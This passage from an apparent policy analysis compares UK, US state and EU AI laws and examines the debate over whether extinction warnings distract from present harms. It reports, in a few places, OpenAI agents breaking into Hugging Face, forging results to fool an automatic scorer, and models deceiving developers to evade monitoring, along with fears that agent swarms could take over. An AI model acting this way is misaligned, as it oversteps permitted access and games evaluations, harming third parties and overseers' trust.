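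Parliament is now discussing whether to remove that right, as some other jurisdictions have begun to do by placing binding duties on developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit deployment.

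Ministers had so far proposed less. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, describes planned changes to existing legislation and a new system for responding to incidents. The government also tabled a clause in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would close much of the gap in access, but the clause has no legal force until Parliament passes it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute is to receive another £120 million. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

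The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since made AI a personal priority. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warns of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control, and promises to seek an international agreement when the UK leads the G20 in 2027. He has asked companies to be transparent but does not say in the announcement that he will require it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who attributes his change of mind to a letter from the institute and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

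Discrimination is missing from both the committee's list of ten gaps and the four safeguards Burnham wants other countries to accept. A critic could reasonably see that as a sign of distraction, although actual attacks did much to put security on the agenda. The committee also gave digital rights their own chapter, and its liability proposals could help people already harmed as well as victims of a future disaster.

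### Attention and grants in 2023

In late 2023, after about half a year of heavy coverage of existential risk, Grunewald looked beyond Britain and asked whether present harms were getting less attention or money. His evidence included new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism.

His main policy example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of existential risk diverts resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". On Twitter, well-known critics of the extinction debate gained followers faster during the coverage than before it, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to argue the other side.

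Grunewald compared searches in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the extinction coverage with searches in the months afterwards. Searches rose for 11 of 14 topics, which included present harms and the people and organisations who work on them. But ChatGPT had also made people more curious about AI in general, so he used a statistical model to separate that effect from the effect of interest in existential risk. For ten topics, he could not distinguish this last effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), the model implied a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. It implied a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics".

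Grunewald mentions only copyright as a possible exception to his finding that interest in present harms had not fallen. The 95 percent interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, from −0.24 to −0.02, though the effect is small. He admits that the model wrongly assumes no hidden factor drives both kinds of interest. The model also implies that coverage of existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on that risk.

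The evidence on funding is easier to interpret. Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to organisations that work on present harms. The table compares 2021 with 2023 for the three cases where his list makes this possible, using yearly averages calculated from his figures.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.11m, then $0.44m |
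| Ford to DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.33m, then $0.55m |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.10m, then $0.18m |

In addition, ten American foundations promised on 1 November 2023 to spend more than $200 million on present harms, without saying by when.

These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they don't rule out a slow decline. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, and Grunewald was unsure whether MacArthur had made its 2023 grants before or after the coverage began. The last MacArthur grant to DAIR that he lists was $1 million in 2021. His data stop more than a year before the UK institute dropped bias as a focus.

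The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Climate change might have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but Grunewald cites an expert who thinks it did not, because rich countries had largely dealt with air pollution first. He found each kind of evidence weak but the combination fairly persuasive. He also came to think the dispute was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would no longer argue about distraction.

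### AlgorithmWatch's answer

In September 2025 Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argued that longtermist ideas do draw resources away from work on present harms. They cite Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. They write that it has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is about 250 times the largest grant in the table. However, they took the $336 million figure from a 2023 LessWrong post and don't say how many years it covers.

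They also looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of August 2025. They saw many jobs on speculative dangers and fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society, but they call this a qualitative inspection and give no counts. As evidence of political influence, they report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the foundation had access, but it doesn't show that Heinrich would otherwise have done more about discrimination.

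Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could help each other. They think this fails in practice because longtermists will always rank extinction first. They add that longtermists may neglect dangers with a long chain of causes, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone. They acknowledge that this last point needs empirical research.

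Their figures are compatible with Grunewald's, because work on discrimination can grow even while extinction research has far more money. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the warnings.

### What would show displacement

A convincing test of whether concern about extinction draws resources away from work on bias would follow money or staff that could have gone to either. A foundation committed to AI ethics is unlikely to switch, and one that has only ever focused on extinction has no bias funding to divert. The UK institute is a better subject because its remit covered both until February 2025.

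To tell whether extinction warnings displaced the institute's work on bias, researchers would need its spending and staff time on each topic since 2023. They would also need the same figures for Kyle's department, because the work has not shrunk if another office took it over with equal resources. If extinction warnings displaced the work, most of the freed money should have gone to research on loss of control. If security policy displaced it, most of the money should have gone to work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, as the creation of the criminal misuse team suggests.

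Comparing Britain with other countries would help to separate the two causes. Some governments heard the same arguments about security and growth but took less interest in extinction. If they cut their work on discrimination just as much, the warnings about extinction were probably not responsible. Internal papers and interviews could show whether British ministers ever weighed one kind of harm against the other, and what their officials stopped doing as a result. Budgets alone might not show this, since a minister can stop asking about a problem long before anyone cuts its funding.

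## Laws on catastrophic risk and laws on discrimination by AI

In 2024 two American states tried to require companies to take care with AI. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk, and Colorado enacted an AI Act to prevent discrimination by AI. Inside Global Tech wrote that SB 1047, if signed, would join Colorado's act as a de facto standard, because Congress had not acted. Neither measure took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado repealed its act weeks before it was due to start. Both states have since enacted milder laws.

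If the accountability claim holds for legislation, we should expect laws on catastrophic risk to require less of companies than laws on harms people already suffer. If the distraction claim holds, we should expect laws on catastrophic risk to advance while laws on discrimination stall.

### The duty of care in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little human supervision, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

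Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, write a safety protocol that outsiders could check, and make senior staff responsible for compliance with the protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. Each year, an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance, and an executive at least as senior as the chief technology officer would have signed a statement to the attorney general.

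The bill required documentation, audits and duties for named people, which are ordinary responsible AI practices apart from the size of the harm. It also required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a critical harm back to the model that caused it, which is a direct remedy for an accountability sink.

The bill's central rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued over violations and sought an injunction, damages and punitive damages. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million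 for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

The drafters expected companies to try to avoid paying. They voided contract terms that passed a developer's liability on to its customers. They also told courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the group had unreasonably arranged its corporate structure to escape liability.

### What became of liability for catastrophe

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) records. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That objection is surprisingly close to the present-harm approach, though he also warned about harm to innovation.

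A year later he signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), written by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Failing to do so, or making a false statement about these matters, carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer in this group.

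SB 53 does not provide damages for a catastrophe, ban the release of a dangerous model or require an audit. The duty of care remains only in the legislature's nonbinding opening findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

The bill was stricter at first. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep confidential their assessments of models used internally.

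New York did the same thing, but faster. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed required large developers to implement safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, read that text as forbidding a company to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

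The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the duty to publish a framework but drops the duty to prevent the harm. It is stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they must give the state the names of their contacts and large owners.

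One clause in the New York act bears directly on the accountability claim, because it states that nothing in the act stops a developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. A developer could try to blame its own model's unexpected behaviour, much as Air Canada once blamed its chatbot. But the clause only preserves an argument that developers could already make, and a court could still reject it.

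Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the same template as the other two. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) emphasise the main addition, an annual independent audit. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

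SB 1047 also included an audit, but its auditor would have checked whether a developer had met its legal duties, including reasonable care against catastrophe. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with an act that mostly requires a developer to write its own framework and follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists publication of the results among the requirements, which may at least embarrass a developer whose framework is weak.

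Illinois legislators also barred private lawsuits under the act. The Daily Herald reports that they added this amendment alongside others that addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI. The changes the newspaper links to those concerns covered auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, so its report doesn't support crediting Anthropic with the bar on lawsuits.

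None of the three enacted laws makes a developer liable for the catastrophe itself, let alone imposes the strict liability that Weil proposed after the Hugging Face break-in. California and New York leave existing law in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. The new duties might even help the plaintiff, because published frameworks make it possible to compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have directed courts to do.

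### The laws applied to the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it's unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the incident. Most of its categories of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes cases where this happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

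OpenAI could argue that the automatic scorer its agents tried to fool does not count as monitoring, or that the agents' small forgeries did not make a catastrophe more likely. SB 1047's definition would have left less room for argument because it included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

Under SB 53, a court can ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Under SB 1047, it could instead have asked whether restarting the tests on 7 July, after an incomplete repair, was reasonable. SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases would not have applied, since the bill exempted use for training and reasonable evaluation, but its duties that began before training would have applied if the model was large enough.

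California legislators had spent two years on bills about catastrophe, but the state's attorney general sued over the incident under an older law on business conduct, the Unfair Competition Law.

### Colorado's retreat from preventing discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring and lending software, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Businesses that used these systems also had to run a risk management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year.

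Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but, according to the National Law Review, asked for revisions before it took effect. He was concerned about its impact on technology companies and about a patchwork of state rules. Legislators tried to amend it over two years and three sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Meanwhile, they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

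xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the act in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that on 27 April a judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. The firm also mentions heavy criticism from industry and an order by President Trump against state AI laws.

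The Colorado AI Policy Work Group proposed a replacement in March, in *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), and Polis signed the final version on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect in January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants and rejects a woman with a low score, it must have given notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days, it must explain the decision in plain language and describe the software's part in it. If she asks, it must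 also name the product and its developer, as far as it has that information.

She can also correct false information about herself, but the employer doesn't have to correct the score. And she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the act, this reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, and must look at the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the software. OpenAI allegedly had no such person reviewing Adam Raine's flagged messages.

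The applicant loses any assurance that somebody checked the software for discrimination beforehand. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, and Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* confirms that it removes the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments. Explanations to individuals are a poor substitute, because discrimination is a pattern across many people. The applicant may learn why the software gave her a low score without learning that it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

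The new law improves accountability in one respect. If she sues under Colorado's existing discrimination law, the court divides fault between the developer and the employer according to how much each was to blame, as Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-jury experiment, point out. The act also voids any contract clause that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory acts. In Colorado, Workday's argument that employers make the decisions might reduce a developer's share of the fault, but the developer could not use a contract to pass its share on to the employer.

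### The six laws compared

The table leaves out minor duties. The two Colorado laws have the same maximum penalty because both rely on the state's general consumer protection law.

| Law | Who owes what to whom | What triggers a penalty | Maximum penalty | Who can enforce it | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers owe the public reasonable care against critical harm, and may not release an unreasonably risky model | A violation that harms people or property, or imminently threatens public safety | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages and punitive damages | Attorney general | An independent auditor, every year |
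| California SB 53 (2025) | Large developers owe the public a safety framework that they follow, and the state reports of incidents | A missing document or report, a false statement, or a breach of the framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Nobody has to |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | As in SB 53, plus a register of developers | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | Nobody has to |
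| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53, plus a register of developers | Failure to comply | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | An independent auditor, every year |
| Colorado AI Act (2024, never in force) | Developers and users owe consumers reasonable care against discrimination | Any breach | $20,000 per violation | Attorney general | Users assess their own systems every year |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers owe users documentation; users owe consumers notice, explanations, correction and human review | A breach that the company doesn't repair within 60 days, where repair is possible | $20,000 per violation | Attorney general | Nobody has to |

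The Illinois penalties come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, and the 60-day rule comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Colorado's $20,000 penalty under its consumer law applies to each affected person separately, so a company that failed to notify 50 rejected applicants could owe $1 million, as much as a frontier developer in California could owe for hiding an incident from the state.

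In California, New York and Colorado, lawmakers began with a duty to prevent harm and ended with a duty to disclose information, whether the harm was a biological attack or a biased hiring decision. The strictest text in the table, SB 1047, was entirely about catastrophe. If the accountability claim were right, talk of catastrophe would produce the weaker duties.

The enacted laws differ more in whom the company must answer to. Frontier developers report to a state office, often confidentially, and publish documents that few people will read. In Colorado, a company must explain its decision directly to the person it turned down, which is closer to Bovens's idea of an actor giving an account to someone it has affected. But that person cannot sue if the company fails to explain, so only the attorney general can impose consequences.

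The catastrophic-risk laws also do not cover most people AI has harmed so far. SB 53 applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No suicide linked to a chatbot comes near this threshold, so SB 53 neither helps nor hurts families like the Raines.

The wording of these laws is some evidence against the claim that describing AI risk as an external doomsday hides its human causes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to the harm. The 2023 extinction statement didn't mention developers, but legislators had to, because a legal duty must be assigned to someone.

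### Safety reports in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some bills would reduce developers' liability if they met certain safety duties. OpenAI supported one such bill in Illinois in 2026, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This protection would have covered negligence, but only for critical harms, so a negligent developer could still have been liable for a single death.

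This is the best legislative evidence for the accountability claim. SB 1047 and SB 3444 both single out critical harm, but SB 1047 did so to increase a developer's potential liability and SB 3444 to reduce it. A company that warns of catastrophe can therefore support "AI safety legislation" that would leave victims of a catastrophe worse off than under ordinary negligence law. Illinois enacted a different frontier law, SB 315, that summer.

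Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 in September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced the bill in 2025 with the support of the non-profit Fathom. His original version would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems a defence if somebody sued them over an injury or damaged property.

Such a bargain gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny. Without one they can refuse, as Anthropic reportedly refused to let the UK's institute test Mythos 5.1. But the bargain disadvantages anyone injured by a system that a certifier wrongly approved. If the developer has a defence and an AI system cannot bear legal fault, a jury can blame only the user and the victim. A statute could therefore cause the same blame leakage that occurred unintentionally among the mock jurors.

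Much then depends on the people who certify and audit. Newsom also signed AB 1405 that month, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan originally proposed to make AI auditors register with the state and to let the public report their misconduct. SB 1047 would have gone further by fining auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. A developer normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who faces no penalty has an incentive to be lenient.

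### Two timetables in Europe

The European Union put both kinds of duty into one law, the AI Act of 2024. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could be enough to hurt a large developer, unlike a $1 million fine.

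The act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were also due to start in August 2026. They require human oversight, documentation and checks on the data used to develop a system. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate. From August 2026 to December 2027, the Commission can fine the developer of a powerful model over systemic risk, while an applicant rejected by a hiring tool has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law.

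This is what the distraction claim predicts, but the Commission gave other reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. European bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and the Commission wanted to reduce the cost of regulation and make European business more competitive. For general-purpose models, by contrast, a voluntary code of practice had been ready since July 2025, giving companies one way to show that they comply with the act. The act's duties on systemic risk also bind only a small number of companies.

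The European rules for large models also cover harms other than catastrophe. The act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so the Commission could use its new powers against a model that discriminates on a large scale.

### Catastrophic framing or cost

The distraction claim's prediction looks half right. Laws on catastrophic risk have advanced in three states and the EU, while Colorado and the EU have postponed or abandoned duties to prevent discrimination. But if the framing were the reason, the duties on catastrophic risk should have stayed strong. SB 53's findings still cite the risk of biological attacks and loss of control, yet its duties are far lighter than SB 1047's. Since the language stayed much the same, something else must have weakened the duties.

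Cost and competitiveness explain more of the pattern. Newsom, Polis and the Commission all referred to innovation, competition or the burden on companies, and Rodriguez conceded that his first law had been "pretty aggressive". None of them gave extinction as a reason to do less about discrimination. Cost also helps explain why the frontier laws survived. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law requires little new of them. It also binds only a few companies, whereas Colorado's first act would have affected employers, banks, insurers, landlords and hospitals, many of which had reason to lobby against it.

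Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and a law on frontier AI might let a legislature feel that it has dealt with AI. Concern about catastrophe can also narrow a bill during drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who listed entrenched inequality and misinformation as risks alongside extinction. The bill itself addressed only harms on a massive scale, so someone else had to write a separate bill on inequality and find the votes for it.

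Musk's record is awkward for both sides. He publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2026 his company challenged Colorado's act in court. There is no sign that his fear of catastrophe led to the lawsuit. But Brauner and Chan had argued that present and future harms have common causes and remedies, and Musk evidently saw no inconsistency in backing audits and a duty of care to prevent catastrophe while his company fought a duty of care to prevent discrimination.

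## The AI companies' warnings of 2026 and their call to slow down

In September 2026 Musk also supported a call by Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI. People who build AI had been issuing public warnings since July. These warnings matter for the accountability claim because a company that describes a danger it is helping to create has an obvious reason to leave out its own role.

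### From the July letter to the November delay

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more joined over the following days. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, in case AI began to automate AI research and progress outran people's ability to control it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

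The letter comes closer to naming a cause than the 22-word statement of 2023. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which identifies who is speeding up and why. But this wording presents the companies as subject to the pressure rather than as a source of it. The grammatical subject of the sentence about the danger is "capability development", and the sentence doesn't name anyone who is accelerating it.

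The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter was as explicit as it could be without losing important signatures. Nate Soares was less forgiving. He objected to the opening line, which says that AI could create a better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed", and imagined engineers using similar language about a bridge that might collapse. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because the public could take it to mean models that break out of tests while signatories could mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous. The Center for AI Safety had also accepted vaguer wording in 2023 to keep signatures.

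Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which he called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

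Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said he agreed about pacing, and OpenAI made the same commitment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

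On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which the signatories accept that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

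The accord therefore names the actors, but it is much weaker on the other parts of Bovens's definition. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, and a company that broke its promise would answer mainly to its own directors. A state might try to treat the broken promise as a deceptive trade practice, but the accord, unlike SB 53, adds no penalty.

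Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law and listed steps the company had taken on its own, including delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also rejected the framing of AI risk as external. People who pictured AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" were wrong, he wrote, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and those who govern it.

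### What the companies might gain

Critics suspect that the warnings benefit the people who make them, possibly through publicity. Salon's writer says a company flatters itself by claiming it could build something able to end humanity, and adds that the claim may attract investors to firms that have not found a way to make a profit. The article's best examples are warnings that came with something to sell, as when Altman warned electricity companies about an AI attack on the grid while offering them OpenAI products that might keep the power on.

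Luccioni and LaCroix make a scholarly version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). In a typical moral panic, newspapers and politicians exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix contend that the panic about AI is inverted, because its main promoters are the executives and investors who profit from AI. They argue that announcing that a technology could destroy civilisation certifies its power and therefore its market value.

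Another possible gain is regulation that favours established companies. If AI is too dangerous for most people to handle, governments may leave it to a few large firms. A dispute that summer over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows why people suspect this motive. Willison points out that Anthropic was not among the signatories of a letter supporting such models. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban. Still, a company that sells access to its models would benefit if fewer people could get comparable ones free, so its safety argument is in line with its commercial interest.

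A third possible gain for the companies is that the warnings divert attention from what they are doing now. The Contrarian's writer objects that by calling the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", OpenAI led people to ask what AI might do next instead of why the company had switched the safeguards off. In Prospect, Philip Ball blames the press as well. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes Emily Bender's complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box".

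### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers all these stories "clearly false". He argues, among other things, that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. By his account, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. He also lists people who left the companies at a cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

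Alexander's other main argument is that the founders had the same fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

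This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. Someone who wrote a warning before the company existed wasn't promoting its products, and a sales motive is an even worse explanation for an employee giving up shares. Alexander also gives the example of Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If critics discredit warnings because of a financial interest, they should discredit his reassurance too.

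His claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" goes further than his evidence, because he offers no survey of company employees to compare with the academics. The signatures on the July letter can't substitute for one, because employees who hadn't signed may have been unworried, nervous about their employer's reaction, or away. By a count that thezvi reprints, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google.

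More importantly, Alexander answers an accusation of lying that two of the critics don't make. Ball thinks the technology companies have told their myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it. The Contrarian's writer accepts that there are "plenty of true believers" and asks why their view became standard in the industry. A belief can spread partly because it suits the people with the money, even if those who hold it are sincere.

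### Motives, benefits and a draft law

Altman's 2015 warning shows how a sincere fear can lead to a policy that benefits the person who holds it. He wanted regulation that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He may have been sincere, but such a rule would favour whichever developers the government counted as good, and within a year he was running an AI developer himself. Amodei openly acknowledges a similar advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial position.

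It is also a mistake to infer that a company warns of a danger because it benefits from the warning. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on Monday 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, but this may not show that caution sells. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says that he published the essay on Monday night, when American stock exchanges had closed. If so, the investors who pushed up the price had not read it.

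Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, offers an explanation that depends less on motive. The paper compares two hopeful essays about AI's future that Altman and Amodei published in autumn 2024. Although the two men were competitors with good reason to sound different, both presented powerful AI as bound to arrive, mentioned risks within an optimistic story, and made companies like their own seem indispensable. Barkett concludes that the rhetoric comes at least partly from the firms' position. Two essays are a small sample, neither was mainly a warning, and a close reading cannot show how the public responded. But unlike the argument about sincerity, this explanation accounts for why people who disagree about so much all describe a future in which they are needed.

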